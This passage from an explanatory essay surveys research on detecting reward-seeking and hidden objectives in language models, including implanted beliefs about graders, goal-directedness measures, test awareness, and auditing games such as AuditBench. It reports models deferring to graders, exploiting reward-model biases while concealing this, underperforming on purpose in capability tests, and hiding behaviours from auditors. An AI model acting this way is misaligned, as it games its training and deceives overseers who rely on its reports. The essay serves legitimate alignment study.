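In many of the remaining answers, the models probably recalled only what the grader wanted. On the four kinds of task where the researchers counted mentions of each authority, the models almost never brought up what anyone else wanted. They may have followed the only preference they recalled, without noticing a conflict. Thinking of the grader first could itself be part of caring about the grader, just as Bob's love of animals affects what he notices on the factory farm. That is a reasonable view of a messy agent,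 but we still wouldn't know what these models would do if they usually considered both preferences.

A model might also treat the grader's taste as advice about good code. In one of the documents, graders regard comprehensions as a sign of expertise. The researchers suggest a test in which the grader's preferences conflict with Python's official style guide, but they have not run it. This explanation cannot account for the broken promises, though.

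I think growing deference to the grader is the most likely explanation, but the evidence comes from a single training run, and the reason for the deference is still unclear.

In the study, a model counts as reward-seeking whether it values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to wanting reward are about as plausible, or more so. Researchers could try to tell these motives apart with further pairs of opposing beliefs, for example that the grader's score will or will not affect the model's later training.

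### Beliefs that do not take hold

If the beliefs don't take hold, both copies will behave like the original model and the gap will shrink, so a small gap is hard to interpret. A large gap shows that at least one belief took hold, but it could mislead if the model absorbed beliefs about the grader more readily than beliefs about users.

A model's goals can affect what it says it believes, so asking it is not an independent check of its beliefs. Højmark and colleagues took the model that pleases the leadership and taught it that EU law prefers comprehensions and the leadership prefers loops. When they asked it what EU law prefers, it was right only 27 per cent of the time. When it was trained on the EU documents alone, it was always right. In a closer study of the model taught both preferences, 18 per cent of the time it recalled both and then gave the leadership's, apparently to please the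 leadership.

### Not knowing how and not wanting to

A model may also want something and lack the skill to get it. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore define goal-directedness as a model's use of the capabilities it has, and not as success at the task. In simplified form, the idea is

goal-directedness = (actual score − chance score) / (score its abilities allow − chance score)

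Suppose a model has to find the cheapest of ten flights. Separate tests show that it can look up and compare prices without mistakes, so it could save 100 dollars compared with picking at random. If it checks only a few flights and saves 60 dollars, it scores 0.6. A model that often misreads prices would score 1 for saving the same 60 dollars if that was the most its abilities allowed.

Everitt and colleagues applied their measure to models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, using four main tasks that combine several abilities. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed.

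A low score does not prove that a model lacks the goal. The model in the flight example might wrongly believe that the remaining flights all cost the same. Telling it that prices vary widely would test this, since a model with the goal of finding the cheapest flight should then check more of them. A model that deliberately underperformed in the separate tests would cause the opposite error, a high score without the goal, because its poor performance on the main task would look like the best it could do.

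Testing coding style largely avoids the problem of skill, since o3 can write both loops and comprehensions. But recalling a relevant fact at the right moment is also a skill, and the later versions of o3 seem to be better at it.

### Side effects and suspicion

Training on documents may change a model's goals as well as its beliefs. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents that discuss a model's tendency to exploit its reward, without demonstrating it, can increase or decrease that tendency.

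Højmark and colleagues' results also show signs of such side effects. Their three authority-pleasing models chose what their authority wanted in 67 to 72 per cent of test cases before the document training and in 37 to 46 per cent afterwards, though each model still favoured its own authority. In the honesty experiment, both copies of the early o3 broke their promises less often than the same version had before training on any documents.

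Swapping the preferences cancels any general push towards comprehensions or loops, but not a push towards caring more about graders. All four versions of o3 learned from the same documents, so such a push could explain the trend only if later versions were more susceptible to it. That is possible, and comparing the models on unrelated tasks before and after the document training would help show whether their goals had changed.

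A model may also recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues tried stating the conflicting preferences directly in the prompt. Both the early and late versions of o3 favoured the grader, but this preference did not grow over training. They argue that a stated conflict looks like a test, and that later models reason more about what the tester wants. In one example, a model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that, so a model seeking reward would look loyal to users.

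This explanation is plausible, but the researchers distrust the prompt version partly because it doesn't show the increase they expected. So the disagreement between the two methods should slightly reduce confidence in the trend. The late version was also generally worse at following instructions in prompts, which could have hidden an increase.

The researchers searched about 80,000 answers from models with implanted beliefs for signs of suspicion and found one in which a model wondered whether the information about grading was a red herring. The search could not detect unstated doubts. Results from Slocum and colleagues are somewhat reassuring, because the beliefs they implanted persisted even in models that knew about the technique. But a reader in a forum discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* asked whether the method works only because developers do not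 yet use such tests in training, so models have had no reason to distrust what they learn from documents.

### Knowing about biases and exploiting them

Samuel Marks and colleagues also used implanted beliefs in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), to build a model with a known goal and see whether others could find it. They used synthetic documents to teach the model that reward models, which score answers during training in place of people, have 52 odd biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

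Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that could examine its weights and training data discovered the objective. Their methods included searching the data, trying unusual prompts, and using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations into more interpretable features. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not discover the objective.

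The best evidence that the model pursued the reward model's approval comes from biases it had never practised exploiting. Finding the documents in the training data would show only that it had read about the biases. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Their documents covered all the biases, but they left five out of the later training, which taught the model to prefer answers that exploited biases. The model began to exploit those five as well. A habit of adding chocolate cannot explain this, because the model had learned about those five biases only from the documents.

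The result depended on the training method. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate answers that exploited biases, it did not generalise to the five new biases. Both models had read the same documents, but only one used what it had read about the new biases to choose its answers.

Confessions are less informative, because a model can repeat a fact about reward models without trying to please them. Before it was trained to conceal its objective, the model would explain that reward models favour film recommendations, which the researchers take as a sign that it knew its objective. But they also counted confessions from an earlier version, which had read the documents but had not yet learned to exploit the biases.

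Their sparse autoencoder had a similar limitation. One feature was active when the model exploited various biases, for example by adding needless decimal places or telling people to vote. It was also active when the model read documents describing the biases. The "green" feature in the poetry experiments was ambiguous in the same way. Suppressing the feature and checking whether the odd behaviour stopped would show whether the feature helps to direct it.

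### Later audits

*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) gave the original puzzle to an AI investigator, which solved it in 13 per cent of attempts. Pooling the findings of many investigators raised this to 42 per cent. Success again depended on interpretability tools and searches of the training data. However, the researchers had also used this puzzle while developing the investigator.

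*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and others from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had behaved that way. The documents were enough to produce the behaviour, so training a model on descriptions of how it behaves can make it disposed to behave that way.

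An AI investigator that could only converse with these models found the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time. The most useful added tool had the models continue many pieces of raw text instead of replying as an assistant, which raised the rate to 58 per cent. Tools that read or changed activations helped less. One that steered models towards honesty reduced the rate to 22.3 per cent, partly because the steered models reported faults they did not have.

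Models trained on documents were easier to audit than those trained on conversations. With the text-continuation tool, the investigator found the behaviour in up to 86.6 per cent of attempts on document-trained models. These models may reproduce parts of the documents, in which case the investigator finds a stored description of the behaviour before seeing the behaviour. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and more strongly trained not to confess, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

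Most of the hidden behaviours in *AuditBench* could be either goals or habits, and identifying a behaviour does not show which it is. An auditor could learn more by changing one of the model's beliefs. For example, the model trained by Marks and colleagues could be made to believe that reward models now dislike chocolate in recipes. It should then leave the chocolate out if it is pursuing the reward models' approval, and keep adding it if it has only a habit.
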